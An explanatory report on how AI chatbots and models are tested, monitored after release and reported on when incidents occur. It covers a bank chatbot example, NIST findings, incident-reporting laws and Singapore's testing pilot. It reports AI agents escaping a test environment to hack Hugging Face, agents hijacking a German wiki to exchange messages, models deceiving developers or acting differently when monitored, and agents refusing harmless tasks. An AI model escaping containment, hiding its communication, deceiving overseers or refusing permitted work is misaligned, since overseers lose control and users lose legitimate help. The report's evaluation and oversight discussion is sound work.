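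The bank could combine the two approaches. It might set a maximum error rate for questions about fees, refuse to release the chatbot after any confirmed leak of a customer's data, and ask a committee from outside the product team to decide the rest. The committee should give its reasons in writing and say what would change its decision.

### Evidence that would justify a pass mark

The bank can work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose customers ask the chatbot a million questions about fees each month, and the bank decides that no more than ten customers a month should lose money because of a wrong answer. If one wrong answer in 50 causes a loss, the bank can allow 500 wrong answers a month, an error rate of 0.05%. It would need about 6,000 test answers, all correct, to be confident of meeting that limit.

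If only one wrong answer in 500 causes a loss, the limit rises to 0.5%, and about 600 answers without a mistake are enough. The right pass mark therefore changes tenfold depending on the share of wrong answers that cause a loss, which few banks are likely to know. A bank could estimate this share by finding several hundred wrong answers in its logs and following up with the customers who received them, which would be more useful than measuring the test score more precisely.

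A pass mark for a whole industry needs evidence from many services. Researchers could give 30 chatbots the same hidden test, then have people rate the harm in random samples of their real conversations. It would take about 23,500 conversations from each service to distinguish one with one harmful reply per 1,000 conversations from one with two. Software would therefore have to do most of the sorting, with people checking a sample of the conversations it passes as well as those it flags.

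If the results show that harm falls sharply once services score above 95%, then 95% is a sensible pass mark. If harm falls steadily as scores rise, no score stands out, and regulators would have to choose a mark based on cost. If scores and harm are unrelated, a pass mark on that test would only give false reassurance, and regulators should drop it.

This method can't work for help with weapons, because it would require waiting for attacks to happen and counting them. The closest substitute is uplift trials combined with expert estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they could do. For ordinary harms, researchers would need to repeat the study after the pass mark takes effect, because a measure can become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

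## Monitoring and incident reports after release

Tests done before a release decision describe a system as it was when tested. Suppose the bank opens its chatbot to the public, and customers start 20,000 conversations a day. Some use it in ways nobody planned, such as asking whether to take out one loan to pay off another, and the supplier updates the model every few weeks. The tests may also have missed rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 conversations, but it would reach a customer about once every five days.

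### One failure, from the first wrong reply to a permanent test

The bank charges a fee for using a card abroad and waives it only for premium accounts. After one of the supplier's updates, the chatbot starts telling some ordinary customers that they don't have to pay it. This happens in one conversation in 2,000, or about ten a day.

**Logging.** The bank's software stores each question and reply with the time, the retrieved passages, the bank's instructions and the model version.

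If staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, they would see a mistake that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 conversations once every ten days on average. By the 3/n shortcut, they would need 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

**Automatic and human review.** A checker compares every reply about fees with the fee schedule. Suppose it catches 80% of the wrong replies and wrongly flags 100 good ones a day. On the first day it flags about 108 replies, and staff confirm that eight are wrong. The random sample is still worth reading, because the checker finds only the kind of error it was built to find.

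Staff would be alerted to the problem by the number of confirmed errors rather than the number of flags. If they normally confirm one error a day, chance would produce eight or more on only about one day in 100,000. A daily count of 100 flags varies by about ten by chance alone, so the problem would not be noticeable there.

To diagnose the problem, engineers replay the eight conversations on the old and new versions of the model, with the same retrieved passages. The old version mentions the premium-account condition, while the new one writes shorter replies and leaves it out, so the documents did not cause the omission.

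The bank goes back to the old version while it rewrites the instructions. It also searches the log for every customer who got the wrong answer, including those the checker missed, and refunds them.

The bank permanently adds the eight questions, and many rewordings of them, to the tests it runs before every change. If none of 300 replies to questions like these contained the mistake, its rate on such questions would be below 1% by the 3/n shortcut.

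### What practitioners told NIST

Practitioners lack trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4. NIST's testing centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one, held with the NIST AI Consortium, with 157 people. About 200 of the participants were outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring and a list of problems.

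| Category | What the bank might watch | A problem that NIST recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does it still work as intended? | Wrong fees after an update | Few reliable sets of correct answers to compare with |
| Operations: is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors: is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who act on a wrong reply | Mostly unhappy users answer surveys |
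| Security: does it withstand attacks and misuse? | Instructions hidden in payment references | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance: does it follow laws and rules? | Replies that breach lending law | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts: does it help people flourish? | Whether customers end up deeper in debt | No settled measures of benefit |

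This method shows what practitioners worry about but not how common each problem is. The literature search stopped in June 2025, well before the agent incidents of 2026. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors.

Some problems affected all six categories. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked abnormal. Developers and deployers also each lack information the other has. A developer doesn't know how people use its model inside a bank's chatbot unless the bank shares that information, and the bank can't inspect the model's training. In the example, the bank could show that the update caused the mistake but couldn't explain why. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which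 teams looked for a hidden objective in a model, and the team without access to the training data failed.

Incident sharing was also weak. Participants didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and companies had little incentive to report either. Monitoring also costs money and needs scarce experts, so a company under competitive pressure may well put it off.

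### What makes a report useful to somebody else

Other banks probably use the same model and may have the same fault. A report that helps them would contain:

- **the definition it meets**, such as "a false statement about a price, made to a customer"
- **severity**: 20 customers over two days, an average loss of $12, all refunded
- **the exact model version**, without which another bank can't tell whether it is affected
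- **context**: questions about fees that have conditions attached, with the right passage retrieved
- **cause**: shorter replies after an update, which left out the condition
- **remedy**: a return to the old version, new instructions and the test questions

With that information, another bank could run the same test the same afternoon. A report saying only that a chatbot "gave incorrect fee information" would be accurate but of little use to that bank.

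Legal reporting forms can omit much of what makes an incident report useful. California's reporting mechanism must require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the statute text published by CounselStack. It doesn't have to require the cause or the remedy. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list questions they had after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. These include how hard the isolated environment was to escape, what the prompts encouraged, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI has since published its own account, but a form like California's would not have required one.

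Good incident records can also be used as test material. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) rewrote 200 entries from the AI Incident Database as general descriptions of a use, then checked whether their tool classified the risk in each entry as relevant. It did for 196 entries, but it also classified the risk as relevant in 33 of 120 invented pairs of uses and risks that were supposed to be irrelevant.

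### Who has to report, and to whom

In July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same definition of a "critical safety incident".

| | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report |
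|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | National authorities; for some systems, the AI Office |
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
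| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials |
| OECD framework and public databases | Nobody | Each database has its own criteria | None | Usually anyone |

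The Article 73 duty has little to apply to yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined.

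California's threshold is very high, since "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach was arguably not reportable under any of the three state laws. This is a good objection, because judging whether an incident shows increased risk requires the details that a report is supposed to supply.

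OpenAI disclosed the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Prompt reporting is also hard to enforce when the law doesn't specify a number of days. OpenAI later reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and the European Commission would not say when the report was filed. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies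 as probes loom*.

Lower reporting thresholds would bring in more reports, and each one takes time from the people trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest an initial brief notice and a full report once the incident is over, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. Learning about near misses before anyone is hurt seems worth the extra work.

None of these laws covers the bank's mistake about card fees, so other banks will learn of it only if someone volunteers the information. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, provides a shared form with 29 criteria, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU wants its reporting to align with the OECD's work. A shared form makes reports easier to combine but doesn't give the bank a reason to submit one.

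California exempts incident reports from its public records law. This may make developers more candid, but companies using the affected model may never learn of the incident.

### Why more reports need not mean more harm

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose chatbot use doubles, failures per use fall by half, and the share of failures that are reported rises from 10% to 30%. The number of reports triples, even though the number of failures stays the same and each use is half as risky.

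Duplicates distort the count further. The OECD's incident monitor has at least five entries about the Hugging Face breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and three more entries followed within a week. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), added in August, covers a two-week halt in development and tighter security, which were meant to prevent harm. The monitor relies on news stories, and participants in NIST's workshop complained that incident monitoring in general depends too much on press coverage.

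A low count is just as hard to interpret. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first anonymised summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists no incidents, there may have been no serious ones, developers may have missed them, or the reporting threshold may have excluded them. Incident databases are much more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring whether AI is becoming safer.

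### Privacy, and models whose makers see nothing

The log the bank used to find its mistake also records what customers said about their debts, divorces and illnesses. Removing names is not enough to protect their privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity in an incident report could identify the agent's user. They also cite work on chat logs in which software for detecting personal information missed most of the sensitive sexual content.

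One compromise is to show analysts only groups of similar conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool gives such aggregated results, but its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. If the bank's analysts can see a topic only once it involves 50 customers, a mistake that affects ten more customers each day stays hidden for five days. The bank could instead mask account numbers, let a few trained staff read flagged conversations, and delete the rest after a fixed period. It would then lose some evidence of slow changes, which can be detected only in long records.

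The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually has no log of its use. If the bank runs such a model on its own servers, only the bank sees the conversations. If somebody runs it on a home computer to produce abuse images, perhaps nobody else sees anything. The maker therefore learns about failures mainly from incident reports by deployers and hosting companies. It can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. One advantage for the bank is that its copy never changes without its knowledge, so it can replay an old failure exactly.

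### Whether monitoring reduces harm

NIST's participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, from field studies to incident monitoring. They wanted to know who should monitor and who must fix any problems found, how often to check, when a change from the baseline should trigger action, which pre-release measurements remain useful after release, and how to divide the work between software and people. Researchers could answer several of these questions by testing different monitoring schedules and sample sizes on the same stored logs and comparing how soon each detects a known failure.

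This would show which monitoring finds failures fastest, but not whether customers come to less harm. To test that, researchers could recruit 40 similar services and randomly choose 20 to start the full loop at once and 20 to start a year later. Independent reviewers would have to rate random conversations from all 40 by the same standard, without knowing which services had started, and follow up on what harm the wrong replies caused. Researchers couldn't use each service's own incident count to measure harm, because better monitoring would find more incidents.

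With 20 services in each group, such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.9 standard deviations across services. Comparing each service with its own record from before the trial would make smaller differences detectable. The researchers should also record how long each failure lasted and how often it came back after a repair. If the monitored services find more failures but the same ones keep returning, the problem is in the repairs or the permanent tests, and more logging won't help.

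## How shared trials become standards

Banks can learn from each other's incident reports, but they still need a common way to test their chatbots. Testers usually develop a shared method by trying their own methods on real systems, comparing results and writing down what worked. Singapore has gone from a trial in early 2025 to a proposal for an international standard.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot (*Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). By May, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation, had paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or intended for live use. The testers had to be from outside the organisation and examine the application itself, not just the model or the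 company's paperwork.

Most of the applications were for staff. The bank UOB entered a chatbot that answers employees' questions, much like the assistant for leave and expenses. Other entries included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport's public chatbot and a service that checks whether a message is a scam.

The risks that mattered depended on the use. The scam checker's owner worried about attackers getting it to label a fraudulent message as genuine. A company that provides customer service chatbots in Malaysia worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Ready-made benchmarks don't cover such specific risks, so testers rarely used them except for general risks such as toxic content.

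The most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 pairs, was finding or making suitable test data. Changi General Hospital had past patient records, but people had to label them before software could use them for testing. For the airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and had a language model write many questions for them. Some testers also struggled with confidentiality rules, slow connections and a lack of access to experts. Planning took up so much of the pilot that most tests used only a few hundred cases, too few to rule out rare faults.

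The hospital's test shows why it helps to look inside an application. The tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends when to have the next check-up. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with an expert's version. It then compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what the tool should have recommended. Both of these added checks used ordinary code, so they didn't depend on a language model's judgement. With them, Softserve could tell whether an error came from reading the reports or from applying the guideline.

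Most testers used language models as graders, and most also used people. (The pilot's report gives the counts as 14 and 13 in its text but reverses them in its table.) AI Verify Foundation concluded that automated graders are necessary at scale but need careful instructions and extensive checks against human judgement. One reason is that a familiar measure can have two meanings. "Faithfulness" may be the share of claims that the source supports or the share that it doesn't contradict. The staff assistant's reply about parental leave would score 50% by the first definition and 75% by the second. An average can also hide an error in the most important fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report.

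Subject experts had to help choose the risks, define the measures, label the data, check the graders and interpret the results. According to the foundation, organisations accept this in theory but underestimate how much of the experts' time it takes.

The pilot's main weakness as evidence is that the organisers deliberately didn't ask for the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it means the pilot shows what testers do and not which methods find the most faults. Participants wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result. The pilot couldn't measure how much testers' results differ now, because nearly every application had only one tester.

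### The sandbox and the international proposal

Singapore turned the pilot into a standing programme on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes its terms. A test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The sandbox doesn't provide a software environment for testing, and taking part brings no regulatory approval.

An application must also add something new to what the organisers already know. This rule produces a varied collection of cases, but it could exclude a second staff chatbot that closely resembles the first. A standard most needs repeated tests of similar products, because they show whether a method gives stable results.

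Singapore has also proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a technical specification for assessing the quality, including the safety, of systems that produce text from text prompts. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the specification builds on IMDA's testing toolkit and Starter Kit. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the Starter Kit draws on the pilot. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal's text as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. The text cites both joint tests by government institutes and Japan's guide to red teaming, but doesn't mention the pilot.

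The document would cover benchmarks, red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation, but not attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. It is meant to set objectives without numerical requirements, so it won't specify a minimum number of prompts.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum number of test prompts. A novelist's writing aid needs fewer tests than a hospital's summary tool, and a fixed minimum tends to become the amount that everybody does. But the proposal is also meant to produce comparable results. Suppose two suppliers follow the specification and report no failures, one after 50 prompts and the other after 5,000. By the 3/n shortcut, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% for the first supplier, but only 0.06% for the second. The specification could make such results comparable without a minimum by requiring every report to state the number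 of prompts and the resulting uncertainty.

In June 2026, ISO listed the project as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the start of the drafting stage, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. Suppliers can't yet claim to comply with the standard.

### Governments testing the same models

The International Network has run three joint tests, mainly to improve methods rather than to rate models.

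| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents; two others for hacking tasks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
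| Largest disagreement | 9.4 points, between two institutes | 18.9% of replies, between an automated judge and people | 41% of runs, between an automated judge and people |

In the 2024 test, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on reply length and extracted the final answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means that more than 60% of the errors it had counted against the model came from the test.

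On the reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, mostly because the US team had spent extra time improving its prompts while the others gave basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong, but a reader who saw only the scores might think the institutes had tested different models.

For the 2025 language test, Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and institutes with fluent speakers checked the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of replies in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common disagreement occurred when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the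 judge marked the reply acceptable because of the warning.

Translation alone doesn't make a prompt suitable for another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model had no infringement to refuse there.

The mid-2025 test moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other on the fraud and leak tasks. The failures include runs in which an agent refused a harmless task or couldn't carry it out, as well as those in which it acted dangerously. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution.

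Depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of runs and the other on 23–41%. People passed only about 35% of all runs, so a judge that failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, and neither automated judge did better than that in its worst languages.

In the hacking tasks, the institutes varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made little difference. Running each task ten times instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty, and neither model gained much from having more than a million tokens. Testers with little money could use these results to decide where to save, but they should recheck them on newer models, which may make better use of extra tokens.

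### What changed between rounds

After the language test, the institutes used two automated judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task, and recorded invented content and inconsistent reasoning as well as passes and failures. They also kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheets on which people marked the results, so that the verdicts wouldn't influence the marking. This makes the human marks more trustworthy and may also explain part of the rise in disagreement, although the tasks were harder too.

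Vij and colleagues had recommended several test runs in every language, but the published fraud and leak results again come from a single run for each model and language.

The Network now has a best-practice document for automated tests, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to give particular attention to agents next. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

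### How companies share what they learn

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes papers on testing and safety practice. In 2025, its members also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The bank can read the papers, but it doesn't receive the information that members share privately.

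Companies also learn from governments that test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute access to their systems. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Other companies benefit from such findings only if somebody publishes enough detail for them to look for the same flaws.

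Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that both companies are also expanding their work with private evaluators, and notes doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The joint tests suggest part of an answer, since the 2024 teams found their mistake only because they could read one another's code and logs.

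NIST has tried to turn experience into standards faster by using "zero drafts". It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a draft, then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Many proposals start with little more than a title, so a nearly complete text could save months of drafting. ANSI (2025) describes several rounds of public input before submission, which allow comments from people who would never sit on a standards committee.

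The pilot project covers testing and the documentation of models and data. In August 2026, 17 months after the announcement, NIST still listed the testing draft as an outline. The draft will offer a general framework and won't focus on specific methods, so it won't include steps two laboratories could follow to get comparable scores.

### What companies and governments keep to themselves

Some testers in Singapore's pilot didn't want to reveal how they attack a system or how their clients' applications work. The results of the two joint tests from 2025 also don't show which model got which score. Promising confidentiality persuades companies to take part, but it means the bank can't use the results to choose a supplier.

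Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a promise to hold back any model that fails a shared test could look like such an agreement. Companies take less legal risk if they share a test method but each decides alone what to do with the results. It is also safer to develop the method in an open standards body than in a private meeting, because outsiders can see what the companies agreed to.

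A full account of a successful jailbreak helps the next attacker. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and jailbreak details. Withholding test questions also keeps them out of training data.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in time for a deadline of 1 August 2026. The framework covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026: *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Under the order behind it, the government asks companies to show it powerful models before release (CBS News: *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them (Constantin, 2026: *The White House says its AI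 framework is done*).

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish which models the framework covers, how testers work and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions. Until it does, outside researchers can't point out mistakes in the method, and other countries can't adopt it.

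### Whether early standards freeze weak methods

A method can stay in an official document after people learn that it is flawed. In a small example from Singapore's cycle, the Starter Kit gave a mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for catching a very rare failure. The figure had appeared eight months earlier in the pilot's report, in a guest article by a co-founder of Guardrails AI. If it had gone into an international standard, testers around the world might have used it for years.

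ISO/IEC 42119-8 avoids this danger by leaving out figures, but it could become outdated because it covers only text. The agent test showed that methods from chatbot testing can work very badly when a model takes actions.

Standards can expire. ISO and IEC review a technical specification after three years and recommend that it last no more than six. Six years is far too long for a set of test questions but reasonable for a rule such as "check the automated judge against people". It would make sense to put the durable rules in the main text, and the figures and examples in an annex that lapses after a year unless somebody renews it.

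Version numbers also help if every test report states which version the tester used. Guidance can change quickly. In May 2025, Singapore consulted on a draft of the Starter Kit that covered four risks, and in January 2026 it published version 1.0, which covered five. Scores from different versions may not be comparable, but testers can limit this problem by running both versions on a few of the same systems and publishing the difference in scores.

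Waiting can also let errors go unnoticed. Without a shared method, each of the three institutes in the 2024 test could have published its own score, and nobody would have known that one was wrong by six points.

### Whether large firms write the rules to suit themselves

Large firms can spare people for years of committee work, and they know more than most about how AI systems fail. A firm can use these advantages to favour a test that its own product passes easily, or a procedure that small rivals can't afford. Testing firms have interests too. Those in Singapore's pilot asked for an accreditation scheme, which could protect buyers from incompetent testers but also keep out new competitors.

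The American framework is a worse case because the public can't see its rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that previewed it were the big ones and that open-source developers were largely left out. A small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, or object that the test assumes control that nobody has over a freely downloadable model.

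Open comment is the usual remedy and does bring in more people, but reading a long draft and writing a useful reply takes time and money. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had a comment on the testing outline ready in September 2025. That comment, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), praises the process as inclusive. Civil-rights groups also comment on NIST's drafts, as they did on benchmark tests, but the right to comment doesn't oblige NIST to change anything or explain why it hasn't.

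Only countries vote in ISO and IEC, which makes it harder for a single firm to capture the process. More than 35 national bodies attended the committee's meeting in April 2026, according to IDM. Companies can still influence a country's position through the experts they supply. Standards bodies could make this influence more balanced by paying for consumer groups and small firms to take part, publishing who employs each drafter, and answering every substantial comment in public. Large firms could still contribute their experience, which is necessary for a good standard.

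### Whether a cycle has improved practice

The clearest evidence comes from the 2024 mathematics test. After the institutes compared their work, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6, and the reason was visible in the logs. The comparison improved measurement on one easy test of one model, but it didn't make the model safer. The fixes to ChatGPT Agent made that product safer, but they came from a private test rather than a standard.

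The evidence from Singapore's longer cycle is mostly about procedure. The pilot led to written guidance, a standing programme and an international proposal, but nobody has shown that applications tested under the guidance fail less often or that testers who use it agree more closely with each other.

The organisers could use the sandbox to find out whether testers agree. Two firms would test each application with their own methods, and two others would test it with the draft of ISO/IEC 42119-8. If the draft works, the second pair's results should be closer together. If the average gap fell from six percentage points to three, and the change varied between applications with a standard deviation of four points, about 16 applications would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The pilot had 17, but the organisers did not collect the results, which they would have to do this time.
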